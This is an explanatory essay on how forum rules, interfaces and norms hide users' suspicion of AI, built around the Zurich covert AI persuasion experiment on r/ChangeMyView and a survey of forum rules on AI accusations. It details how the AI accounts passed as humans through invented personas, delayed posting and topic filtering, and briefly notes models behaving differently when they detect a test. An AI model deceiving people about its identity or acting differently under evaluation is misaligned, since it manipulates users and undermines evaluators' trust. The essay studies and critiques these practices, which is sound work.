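# How Rules, Interfaces and Social Norms Hide Suspicion, Refusal and Correction from AI Evaluations

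## What field evaluations of AI count, and how a setting can hide it

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, from accounts that passed for ordinary users. In *Can AI Change Your View?* they wrote that the forum's users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The forum has a rule against accusing other users of bad faith. In *META*, its moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) later assured people that this rule would not stop them from discussing the fake AI accounts under the post that revealed the experiment.

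The silence has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps nobody suspected anything, or perhaps some people did but kept it to themselves or said so where the researchers were not looking. The Zurich researchers leaned towards the first explanation and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities unnoticed. The same ambiguity affects other field evaluations of AI that treat a lack of complaints as a finding.

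### What the evaluations try to find out

A field evaluation tests an AI system on people in a real setting, such as a forum, a game, an exam or a workplace. Some evaluations measure detectability, meaning how well people can tell an AI's output from a human's. Others measure persuasion, meaning how often an AI changes what people think or do, or deception, meaning whether it can get people to believe something false, including about what it is. A single experiment often yields claims about more than one of these. The Zurich researchers set out to measure persuasion by counting how many of their comments earned a delta, the mark ChangeMyView users give to a comment that changed their view. Their claim about detectability was a by-product, which they introduced with the word "incidentally".

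The Zurich researchers went into the field because they objected to the artificial conditions of earlier studies, which often used crowdworkers who were paid and knew they were being watched. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is a controlled study of this kind. Its 2,800 participants, recruited through the platform Prolific, gave their consent, discussed a personal dispute over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to take their side, and then rated the chatbot. Because the researchers asked everyone the same questions, nobody has to interpret a participant's silence. But people on a forum argue without pay about things they chose to bring up, and may well behave differently.

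Researchers running a covert field study can't ask people whether they suspected a bot without revealing that one might be involved, so they infer it from recorded behavior. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran two Reddit accounts, one made to look like a typical user and the other like an obvious bot, and gave people symbolic awards with a short message. They then counted the private messages sent back to each account, the number and length of the recipients' new posts and comments, and the votes and replies these attracted. Recipients wrote back more often to the human-looking account than to the bot, and the researchers concluded that people had noticed who sent the award. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on having two accounts to compare. The Zurich researchers had a human baseline for deltas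 but reported none for suspicion.

### Four steps from a reaction to a data point

Before a reaction can count as data, four things have to happen:

1. A person reacts. They begin to suspect the account, want no more of the conversation, or notice a mistake.
2. They decide whether to express the reaction.
3. They find a channel for it, such as a reply box, a vote, a report button or a private message.
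4. The expression survives long enough for the researchers to record it.

People may be silent because the first step never happened and they have nothing to report. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed the Zurich comments after the moderators released them, cites several earlier studies in which people struggled to tell AI-generated text from human text. A setting can interfere with the other three steps. The voicing rate is the share of people holding a suspicion or objection who state it where the researchers can see it. Suppression is anything in the rules, the interface or the social norms that lowers this rate. When the rate is close to zero, the record will be nearly empty whatever people thought.

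A platform rule is a written prohibition or duty that moderators or owners can enforce. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the forum's Rule 3 as it stood in 2021. Under the rule, users were not to accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith. If in doubt, they were to ask clarifying questions, and if still in doubt, to message the moderators. The rule did not mention AI, but if users took it to cover AI, it could hide their suspicions from researchers. One user might stay quiet, another might write to the moderators, whose inbox outside researchers cannot read, and a third might make the accusation anyway and have it deleted by a moderator. Koshy and colleagues also needed the moderators' permission to see reports from users, because Reddit does not release them through its public data service.

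An interface suppresses a reaction when it gives people no way to express it, or lets them express it and then loses the result. Reddit voting is a small example of the second. As Oda and colleagues note, the public data service does not supply the ratio of upvotes to all votes for comments, so a net score of 3 could mean three votes in favour, or ten in favour and seven against. Those seven people reacted, decided to show it and found a button to press, but their disapproval is still lost at the fourth step.

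A social norm is an unwritten expectation that people enforce through disapproval. In a robotics forum thread called *Guidelines Must be Updated*, a poster complained about the treatment of a contributor after another member remarked that a large language model (the kind of AI that writes text) had done "maybe 99%" of the contributor's work. The poster took the remark as unkind and asked readers to put themselves "in that kid's shoes". Anyone following that exchange could see that raising such a suspicion in public can bring disapproval.

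Norms can also keep suspicion from forming. Willison, a commentator who was upset by the Zurich experiment, wrote that he likes to discuss things online in good faith despite the risk of bots. Someone with that habit may never become suspicious, in which case the norm would have produced a real absence of suspicion at the first step rather than suppressed a suspicion that had formed.

Researchers can also lose evidence of suspicion when they exclude deleted posts. The Zurich researchers commented on 1,061 posts, discarded those that were later deleted, and kept 478. If a poster grew suspicious and deleted the thread, it dropped out of the results. There is no evidence that this happened, but more than half of the posts are missing and the reasons for their deletion are unknown. Koshy and colleagues also excluded comments that their writers had deleted, but this removed less than 1% of their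 data.

### Suspicion, refusal and correction

Three reactions carry most of the weight in these evaluations, and each supports a different kind of finding.

*Suspicion* is the belief that a conversation partner may be an AI or may be deceiving. A person can hold a suspicion without saying anything, and it becomes voiced when they state it where the researchers can see it. Researchers use counts of voiced suspicion as evidence of how easily people detect an AI, and as evidence about deception when the lie concerns the AI's identity. If people keep their suspicions to themselves, the AI looks harder to detect than it is.

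*Refusal* means declining to continue an exchange, to do what the AI asks, or to accept its argument. Findings about persuasion depend on it. It is separate from suspicion, since people can know they are talking to a machine and still go along with it. Similarly, the experiment on warning labels found that labels changed how participants saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A rule can make refusal awkward. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) lists the ChangeMyView rules, which allowed people to start a thread only if they were willing to talk with those who replied and could begin within three hours. This gives posters a reason to answer replies they would rather ignore.

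*Correction* is a statement, visible to the researchers, that something the AI asserted is false. Corrections contribute to findings about deception and accuracy. When people withhold them, the AI seems more truthful than it was, or its readers seem more gullible. Personal stories are especially hard to correct. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the 1,532 released comments (43%) claimed some identity or experience in the first person. Such claims can't be true of an AI, which has no childhood or career. ChangeMyView users could in principle have challenged these stories, but r/AskWomen, another Reddit forum, has a rule, quoted by Koshy and colleagues, against debating a user's personal experiences or saying they are wrong.

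| | Suspicion | Refusal | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform rule** | r/ChangeMyView bans accusations of bad faith, in the wording that Koshy and colleagues reproduce | r/ChangeMyView requires posters to converse with those who reply, under the rules in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* | r/AskWomen bans disputing a user's personal experience, as Koshy and colleagues record |
| **Interface** | Bystanders cannot see who gave a Reddit award, so they cannot question the giver, in the set-up that Oda and colleagues used | r/ChangeMyView has a mark for a changed view but none for an unchanged one, so in *Can AI Change Your View?* a rejected comment and an unread one count alike | The CMV Mod Team locked the AI accounts' comments after the experiment, which closed them to replies |
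| **Social norm** | Members of a robotics forum risk a rebuke for saying that an AI did someone's work, as in *Guidelines Must be Updated* | People treat computers as politely as they treat humans, in research that Oda and colleagues cite, and so may hear one out | |

The last cell is empty because field cases that separate politeness from indifference are hard to find. Someone who lets an AI's mistake pass may be polite or may just not care.

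Some of these distortions make the AI look worse. The Zurich count includes AI comments that the poster never read as failures to persuade, which lowers the persuasion rate. A forum's rules can also raise one signal while suppressing another. On ChangeMyView, Rule 4 required users to award a delta once they had acknowledged a change of view, while Rule 3 prohibited accusations of bad faith. Such rules would tend to produce few accusations and a good number of deltas even if a fair number of users had doubts.

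### Errors that look like suppression

Paid crowdworkers may behave differently because they know that someone is observing them. A covert field study avoids this problem, but it does not stop a forum's rules and social norms from suppressing suspicion, refusal and correction, because these apply to users whether or not a researcher is present.

An unrepresentative sample is a different problem from suppression. Koshy and colleagues sent survey links to 8,376 ChangeMyView users and received 798 complete responses. The respondents whose accounts they could check had made a median of 4 comments on the forum in the past month, against 9 among users in general, and their accounts were older. The researchers could adjust for this by giving more weight to the kinds of user who were underrepresented. Reweighting cannot correct for suppression, because the users given more weight are under the same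 rule as everyone else. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the Zurich experiment for lacking controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts. This is also a sampling problem, because if some of the accounts that answered the AI were automated, their failure to raise an alarm is not evidence about human suspicion.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, for instance by being more honest than it would otherwise be. This distorts the evaluation before any participant has reacted, so researchers could record everything participants thought and still draw the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves elsewhere.

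### Preference falsification, exit and voice

Social scientists met the problem of misleading silence long before anyone evaluated chatbots. The economist Timur Kuran wanted to know why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards take nearly everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such failures by separating a person's private preference, the position the person would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference that the person conveys to others. Preference falsification is conveying a preference that differs from the private one. In his model a person with private preference *x* chooses the public preference *y* that maximises

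*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*),

where *R* is the reputational gain or loss from being known to hold *y*, and *N* is the satisfaction of being true to oneself, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. When the reputational stakes are high enough, a government that most people dislike can appear to have their support.

Kuran's model fits AI evaluations well but not exactly. A suspicion is a belief rather than a preference, and Kuran assumes that everyone publicly sides with the government or the opposition, whereas a forum user can say nothing. Silence is presumably easier on the conscience than a false statement, so far more users probably keep a suspicion to themselves than say that a dubious account is human. In Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran later describes the social pressures as "perceived". A rule that never mentions AI could therefore still deter people who believe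 it applies. It could also deter less than its text suggests if people underestimate enforcement. Koshy and colleagues found that ChangeMyView users considerably underestimated how often moderators removed comments.

The other idea comes from Albert Hirschman, also an economist. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he says that when a firm or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change things, which he calls voice. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, in part because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, are often the first to leave. A forum reader who decides that an account is a bot can leave the thread with one click, and the record will look the same as if they had suspected nothing. Some readers would do this even on a forum whose rules, interface and norms welcomed accusations,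 so removing a suppressor should raise the voicing rate, but not to 100%.

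## The ChangeMyView experiment and its claim that no user suspected AI

On r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply to a post has to challenge some part of the opinion, so the Zurich researchers could treat each one as an attempt to persuade. The forum had almost four million users. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short summary the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running, covers their comments on 1,061 posts over four months. Only three of its sentences deal with whether anyone noticed that the comments were written by AI.

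### How the researchers made the comments

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the *Generic* condition, the language models saw only the post's title and text. In the *Personalization* condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the *Community Aligned* condition, the researchers further trained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, to teach it the forum's style and unwritten norms.

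A largely automated pipeline then turned posts into replies:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened new posts and dropped any that called for knowledge from after December 2023, the earliest date at which one of the models' training data ended.
2. The system assigned the remaining posts to the three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
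3. In the Personalization condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the personal details.
4. The system drafted 16 candidate replies. The Community Aligned drafts came from the retrained GPT-4o, and the others from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. A language model acting as judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one was left.
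6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, most often around 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed every comment to make sure that it was not harmful or unethical.

Several of these steps made the comments harder to recognise as AI, whether or not the researchers intended this. The filter kept the models away from recent events, where out-of-date knowledge might have revealed that they were AI. The delay hid how fast they write. A researcher also read every comment to check for harm, and would presumably have stopped any in which the model referred to itself as an AI. These steps make it more believable that users suspected nothing, but they also narrow the claim, because a cheap network of bots without the filter, the tournament and the human reader would probably be easier to spot.

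### What the accounts wrote

The median comment in the archive that the moderators released was 226 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed labeled the comments with Llama 3.3 70B and found that 93% disagreed with the poster or corrected something, and 73% conceded or agreed with something. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% to first-hand experience. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed call this difference the "discursive signature" of the AI accounts.

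A regular on the forum might have noticed that signature, but it is a pattern across 1,532 comments, and a reader of one thread saw what looked like a single confident person citing research. The human figures also come from separate studies. Jaidka and Ahmed left a comparison with human comments in the same threads for future work.

The invented identities would also have been hard to check from a single comment. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the study's plans that let the model make up a persona and past experiences but not lie about facts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the resulting comments. An account named flippitjiBBer wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another mentioned working at a domestic violence shelter, and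 one named genevievestrome wrote "as a Black man". A reader might have found it odd for a man to use the name Genevieve, but a Reddit username is weak evidence of who someone is.

The accounts also gave users few chances to question them. The 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so an account hardly ever came back to a thread after its first comment. Anyone who replied with a probing question would usually have got no answer, which is also what often happens when the other party is human. (The archive may lack some follow-ups. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783.)

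The archive does not show which model wrote a given comment, or in which condition, so it cannot be used to test whether users noticed AI more often in the Generic comments than in those from a model trained on the forum's own style. They should have done so if they were noticing AI.

### Rule 3 during the experiment

The researchers did not mention Rule 3 in their summary. Sources from before and after the experiment agree on the substance of the rule, though none gives its exact wording during the experiment. *Before Name-calling* (Habernal and colleagues, 2018), a study of personal attacks on the forum, describes a ban on accusing others of being unwilling to change their view. Koshy and colleagues reproduce the 2021 text, which bans accusations of bad faith. *MoMoE*, a May 2025 paper on AI-assisted moderation, lists the rule as "No bad-faith accusation".

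The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so accusing someone of posting one means accusing them of breaking the rules and pretending to be someone else. That is not quite the same as accusing a person of arguing in bad faith, but a cautious user could easily have decided that Rule 3 applied.

The CMV Mod Team evidently expected users to think that Rule 3 barred them from commenting about fake AI accounts. The team put its assurance about the rule in the first section of the announcement, "Rules Clarification for this Post Only", for readers wondering how to "comment about fake AI accounts on the sub without violating Rule 3". It added that the comment rules do not generally apply to its own announcements.

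This is good evidence that people close to the forum saw a conflict between the rule and talk of fake accounts. It is weaker evidence about what happened during the experiment, because the moderators wrote it in late April 2025, after the researchers had finished. It does not show how the moderators would have treated an accusation in January, or how many users had the rule in mind when they read a dubious comment.

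Users could also complain to the moderators without the researchers seeing the complaint. They did not have to mention bad faith. According to the moderators, every comment by the AI accounts broke Rule 5, which gave users separate grounds to report it.

### From "never raised concerns" to "never suspected"

Strictly, the researchers' statement that users "never raised concerns" covers only suspicion that users voiced. Their inference that botnets "could seamlessly blend into online communities" depends on users having had no suspicions, or at least not having acted on them. The press soon treated the lack of voiced suspicion as a lack of any suspicion. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that no member had questioned the accounts' identity "or suspected" that humans had not written the comments.

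To get from the silence to that conclusion, one has to accept four premises:

1. Users who suspected an account would have said so.
2. They would have said so where the researchers were looking.
3. Their comments would have stayed up long enough for the researchers to see them.
4. No such comments appeared.

Users who suspected a bot had reasons not to say so. Rule 3 forbade the accusation, nobody could prove it, so there was little to gain from making it, and moving on to another thread was easy. But not everyone obeys the forum's rules. Habernal and colleagues found that even the people who start threads sometimes resort to personal attacks, which the forum also forbids. The experiment's comments appeared in some 1,500 threads, and if many users had felt sure they were talking to a bot, it would be surprising if all of them had obeyed Rule 3. Rule 3 alone therefore explains the silence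 well only if suspicions were fairly rare or fairly weak. Otherwise, some accusations must have gone unseen.

The researchers do not describe checking whether users suspected AI. They explain that the human baseline for persuasion counts a delta awarded at any point in the discussion below a comment, but they give no such definition for suspicion. They may have read the direct replies to each comment, read the whole thread, searched for words like "bot" and "ChatGPT", or just not remembered anyone complaining. It would be strange if nobody on the team had read the replies, given how much work went into the comments, but readers have to assume that someone did.

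Reports and messages to the moderators are a larger gap, because the moderators' announcement gives no count of reports against the accounts. Some signs suggest that convincing reports were rare. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the moderators said they had not known about the experiment while it was running. When they made it public, 13 of the accounts were still active and their comments were still up, although each comment broke Rule 5. If users had sent many well-founded reports about those accounts, the moderators would probably have removed at least some of them. But a moderator could also have received a report about one comment, found no proof either way and left the comment up without suspecting an experiment.

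An accusation of AI use would not necessarily have stayed up, since moderators delete comments that break the rules, as Habernal and colleagues note. How this affected the evidence depends on when the researchers read the replies. If they read them as they came in, they would have seen most accusations before any moderator did. If they collected the threads at the end, deleted accusations would have been missing. The researchers' summary does not make clear which they did, or whether their claim that no user suspected AI covers the posts they discarded because somebody had deleted them.

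So far, the only evidence that no accusation appeared is the researchers' own statement, and nobody appears to have published a check. Jaidka and Ahmed coded the AI accounts' comments but not the replies to them. The most direct check would be to read those replies and then search the moderators' records for reports about the accounts and for removed comments that mentioned AI. Without the moderators' help, an outsider could only read the replies, and even that has become harder because, as Administrata reports, hundreds of the AI comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the story broke.

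Nobody seems to have searched the comments on the announcement for signs of earlier suspicion either. There were about 1,500, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, and Rule 3 did not apply to them. The moderators had named the accounts, so anyone who had wondered about one of them in January could now say so. Some people would no doubt have claimed suspicions they never had, but a user who could point to an old report or private message would be hard to dismiss.

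The users' silence is better evidence against confident suspicion than against mild doubt. A user who was certain that an account was a bot had a reason to try to get it removed and a private way to do so. Someone who merely thought that a comment sounded a bit like ChatGPT would probably have scrolled on, with or without Rule 3. Such doubts may not matter much to someone running a botnet, since they won't shut it down if nobody acts on them, but they matter for detectability because researchers want to measure mild doubts too.

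The experiment was also very small compared with the forum. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports the researchers' estimate that their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day, or around 0.2% of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts. The researchers offered the figure to show that they had hardly disturbed the forum, but it also weakens their inference about botnets. At that volume, few users would have met the same account often enough to notice that its life stories were inconsistent. A network large enough to sway a forum would give users many more chances to compare those stories.

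### Reddit's removal of 21 accounts

Reddit caught most of the accounts, even if users did not. According to Ho, the researchers said they started with 34 accounts and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks. A shadow-banned user can still see the forum, but Reddit hides their posts from everyone else.

According to Administrata, the researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters. The moderators wrote that Reddit's administrators had removed accounts for breaking its terms of service. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as saying that the company was "able to detect many of these fake accounts". But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also quotes him as saying that the company had not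 known about the research ahead of time. These statements are compatible if the filters flagged the accounts for behaving like spam and nobody at Reddit realised what they were.

In that case, Reddit detected suspicious accounts, not necessarily AI writing. A platform can typically see how accounts sign up, where they log in from and how they behave across the site, while a user sees a username and a few paragraphs of text. So the bans don't show that the comments read like AI or that users should have noticed anything.

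Comparing Reddit's 62% (21 of 34 accounts banned) with the users' apparent zero is unfair to the users, because every ban leaves a record, while a user's doubt leaves one only if the user voices it. There is also no figure for how many genuine accounts the same filters banned by mistake, and a filter can catch many bots by banning many accounts.

The bans may explain part of the users' silence, since nobody can raise concerns about a comment they cannot see. The released archive contains comments by 33 accounts. If these are among the 34 that the researchers described, Reddit shadow-banned at least 20 of them. Some of the banned accounts' comments were presumably visible for a while before the ban, and others may never have been visible. The researchers did not mention the bans in their summary, so it is unclear whether the 1,061 posts include any where the AI's comment was hidden.

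After the first two weeks, users met mainly the 13 accounts that had got past the filters. Some of the same things, such as a new account posting nothing but long arguments, may trigger the filters and make readers suspicious. If so, the accounts easiest for people to spot were gone early. The researchers ended their summary by urging platforms to develop "robust detection mechanisms", but did not mention that Reddit's existing mechanisms had already stopped most of their accounts.

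A commentary in Pursuit asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts if it could detect them during the study. Reddit banned 21 of the accounts without waiting for a complaint. The simplest explanation for the other 13 is that Reddit had not detected them. Lee's "many" would fit this, though he did not say which accounts he meant.

### The dispute and the end of the study

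The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and then told the forum on April 26. The researchers defended themselves through a Reddit account called LLMResearchTeam. Their further objection to artificial studies was that only people unaware of the persuasion would behave as they would with a malicious actor. They apologised for any disruption but said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. According to Administrata, they also said that they had honoured the spirit of the ban by reviewing each comment, and that the forum had received the comments well, with more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas. Upvotes are poor evidence that nobody suspected AI, since a user can like an argument and still suspect that AI wrote it.

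The moderators said that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They objected to the false identities and to the profiling of individual users. In instructions that 404 Media published, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The moderators also complained that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They doubted that the study had taught anyone much, because OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users.

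One of the moderators, u/DuhChappers, told Retraction Watch that the moderation team was "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers" who approached it first. The moderators hold the reports, private messages and record of removed comments, which might show whether users suspected AI. The researchers gave up any chance of seeing these during the experiment by keeping it secret from the moderators.

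The university's position shifted within days. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. In its reply to the moderators' complaint, the university said it had formally warned the principal investigator, but it called the risks minimal and argued that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. Lee then announced that Reddit was preparing "formal legal demands". By the end of April, a university spokesperson had told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish the results, and that the committee would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

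Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Someone withdrew public access to the draft on Google Drive, and Retraction Watch replaced its link with a copy it had downloaded. Because the paper was not published, the researchers never had to explain to reviewers how they had established that users "never raised concerns".

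## Forum rules on accusing others of using AI, and what accusations show

Under Rule 3 of r/ChangeMyView, users who suspected a bot could only ask polite questions or message the moderators privately. Science Forums removes accusations of AI use, while Wikipedia lets editors publicly label text they think an AI wrote. An evaluator who counted accusations would probably get very different totals on these two sites, even if the same AI had posted the same text on both.

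### Which channels the rules close

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asks users not to post "insinuations about astroturfing, shilling, brigading, foreign agents, and the like". (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and shilling means promoting something while hiding one's interest in it.) Its guidelines tell users who are worried about abuse to email the moderators, who promise to look at the data. Users can also flag a bad comment, but the guidelines ask them not to post that they have done so. Someone who follows these guidelines can therefore report a suspected bot without leaving any public trace of the suspicion.

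The site bans AI-generated comments, but its guidelines do not specifically mention accusing someone of posting them. dang, one of the moderators, wrote that users were welcome to downvote or flag comments they thought an AI had generated. dang considered "calling out" such comments "more of a grey area", because accusers have many ways to get it wrong and break the guidelines themselves, but was unsure how to make this precise.

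Some of the site's rules are not on the guidelines page. In December 2025, the user embedding-shape asked in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* whether the guidelines should cover pasted chatbot answers. Another user, tptacek, replied that the moderators had already ruled against generated comments, and that their rulings work like court precedents. A researcher who reads only the guidelines page therefore can't tell how free regular users feel to accuse someone of using AI.

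Science Forums, a discussion site, is much more explicit. swansont (2024), a moderator, reminded members that accusing people of being bots or of using AI was off-topic, and a month later added that such posts would go in the trash can. Members could still ask for clarification or links to sources. Those with real evidence that someone had used AI were to report the post and include the evidence.

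People can apply even a strict rule to posts that its wording doesn't cover. In May 2025 a member said they often used AI to rephrase their posts and asked whether the rules allowed it. Another member, iNow, advised them to "speak with your own voice". swansont took this for an accusation and replied that no acceptable option "includes accusing someone in a thread". iNow protested that the advice was sincere, and swansont apologised four months later. Until then, readers of the thread could have concluded that it was safer not to mention AI at all.

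In May 2023, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, issued a private policy that restricted its moderators rather than its users (Stack Exchange, 2023). It told moderators to ignore or decline any report of AI use that relied on intuition or an online AI detector. They could accept only a voluntary admission by the post's author as evidence, though carelessly pasted text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, could count as an admission. Moderators could still act against someone who posted many poor answers if they treated it as a quality problem. Under this policy, a count of users suspended by moderators for using AI would have been close to zero, however many people had reported them.

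The moderators went on strike, and by late July the company had replaced the policy. The two sides agreed on some rules of thumb for recognising AI text. According to a comment by Makyen under an announcement from Stack Exchange (2023), the moderators asked the company not to publish these rules. Keeping them secret makes it harder to disguise AI text, but outsiders also can't tell which suspicions the moderators would act on.

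Wikipedia lets editors raise suspicions of AI use publicly. In March 2026 its English edition prohibited editors from using language models to write article text, except for basic copyedits and translation. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the policy's warning that some people write like a language model, so style alone cannot justify sanctions. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* quotes the policy's further advice to consider whether the text complies with the core content policies and to look at the editor's recent edits. These limits apply to sanctions, and editors can still tag any page they think contains AI text with a template that displays a banner and has a field for the reason. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026, about half of which included a reason (*Contextuality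 and Contradictions*, 2026).

| Forum | What the rules close or discourage | What stays open | What an outside researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | Public insinuations, and announcing that one has flagged a comment | Vote, flag, email | Accusations that users make anyway |
| Science Forums | Any accusation of AI use in a thread | Questions, requests for sources, reports with evidence | Questions, and accusations that the moderators have not yet binned |
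| Stack Exchange (May 2023 policy) | Action by moderators on intuition or detector results | Action on poor quality or on the author's own admission | Little that separates suspected AI use from poor quality |
| Wikipedia | Sanctions based on style alone | A public tag on the page | The tag, any reason given and usually the editor who placed it |

A forum could record suspicions of AI use without publishing them. In *What's forum's position on using AI text generation?*, a thread on a forum for users of the painting program Krita, a moderator mentions that members have a separate option for reporting AI content. Moderators get a usable count because these reports aren't mixed with reports of spam and rudeness, as they would be with a general flag button, but the count covers only members who bother to report.

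### Why forums restrict accusations

The main reason for these rules is that accusers are often wrong. Hacker News says that insinuations of astroturfing and the like are "usually mistaken". swansont complained that several members had made accusations without evidence, apparently because they found someone's syntax unusual. People writing in a second language or using translation often have unusual syntax, and swansont compared calling them bots to mocking an accent.

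Stack Exchange ran AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and the detectors attributed 32% of them to an AI, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. It also compared suspensions for AI use with each country's share of participation. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their participation would imply, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company took this as a sign of bias against non-native English speakers. A commenter objected that people in some countries may use ChatGPT more, and the country figures alone don't show whether that is true. The false-positive rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how many people were using AI, but it applies only to the detectors of 2023.

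*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old OpenAI detector, built to recognise text from GPT-2, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. The gap is small, and some of the posts may have come from an AI. The experiment tested only software, so it does not show whether human readers make the same mistake.

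False accusations can hurt the people accused and drive contributors away from a forum. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who wrote a comment to help someone and was told that it was AI. Her profile showed about a dozen such disputes in five months, and some of the accusations verged on harassment. DevClass quotes Philippe Beaudette, Stack Exchange's vice president of community, as saying that excessive suspensions might be "turning away a large number of legitimate contributors". Stack Exchange never published the data behind this claim.

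Even without a rule, an accusation of AI use can sound rude. Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed high school students and undergraduates in Vermont and showed them a short conversation in which one person says "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took the remark as a way to dismiss or scold the other person rather than as a guess about who wrote the text. Someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote a comment may therefore hesitate to ask.

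### How common AI rules are on Reddit

Nobody seems to have counted the forums that restrict accusations of AI use. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) counted rules about using AI, based on the published rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits (Reddit's individual forums), collected in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The share of subreddits with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and from 8.4% to 17.1% among the largest 1%. Over half of the AI rules were outright bans, about 31% mentioned images, and fewer than 7% mentioned text.

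The researchers sorted these rules by which uses of AI they allowed and why, and had no category for rules about accusing others. The researchers would also have missed a general ban on alleging bad faith, such as Rule 3, because it does not mention AI. So a low percentage in their data does not mean that few subreddits discourage accusations.

According to the figures, most subreddits had no written rule against AI text in late 2024, when the Zurich experiment began. A user who suspected a bot on one of these subreddits would have had no obvious rule to cite in a report. ChangeMyView banned undisclosed AI comments, so its users had a better reason than most to complain privately. If a similar experiment on a subreddit without such a ban produced no reports, that would be weaker evidence that nobody had suspected anything than it would be on ChangeMyView.

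### What people accuse when they are free to

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that evaluators could rely on accusations of AI use as a guide to AI text, even on a forum where people make them freely. Miklian and Katsos analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to judge a sample of 7,500 accusations. They also coded 300 confirmed accusations by speech act, meaning what the accuser was doing with the words, such as mocking someone or protesting.

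The share of accusations with a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both platforms. "AI slop" and its variants made up 94% of the pejorative mentions, and the dominant tone moved from mockery towards gatekeeping, or telling people that their writing does not belong. The researchers also tracked older words such as "shill" and "astroturf" to check whether people had become more hostile to anything inauthentic, but found no similar rise. Hacker News's guideline against such insinuations may have limited the use of these words there, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the contrast also appeared on Reddit.

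Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with matched comments that had not. Prose features that are statistically more common in AI text than in human text did not predict which human comments people accused, which suggests that accusers were not responding to those features. The researchers conclude that accusations police who seems authentic and do not screen for AI.

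That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test shows. The test shows what does not trigger false accusations against humans, but readers could accuse humans almost at random and still accuse AI accounts more often. To settle this, researchers would need to take comments known to come from an AI, such as those in the Zurich archive, and compare how often they drew accusations with how often human comments in the same threads did.

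Book reviews show a similar pattern, though the sample is tiny. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines 36 marketplace reviews that accuse a book of being AI-generated. Seven give no evidence. Some reviews accuse two books that cannot contain text from a language model, apparently because the reviewers found the writing generic or repetitive.

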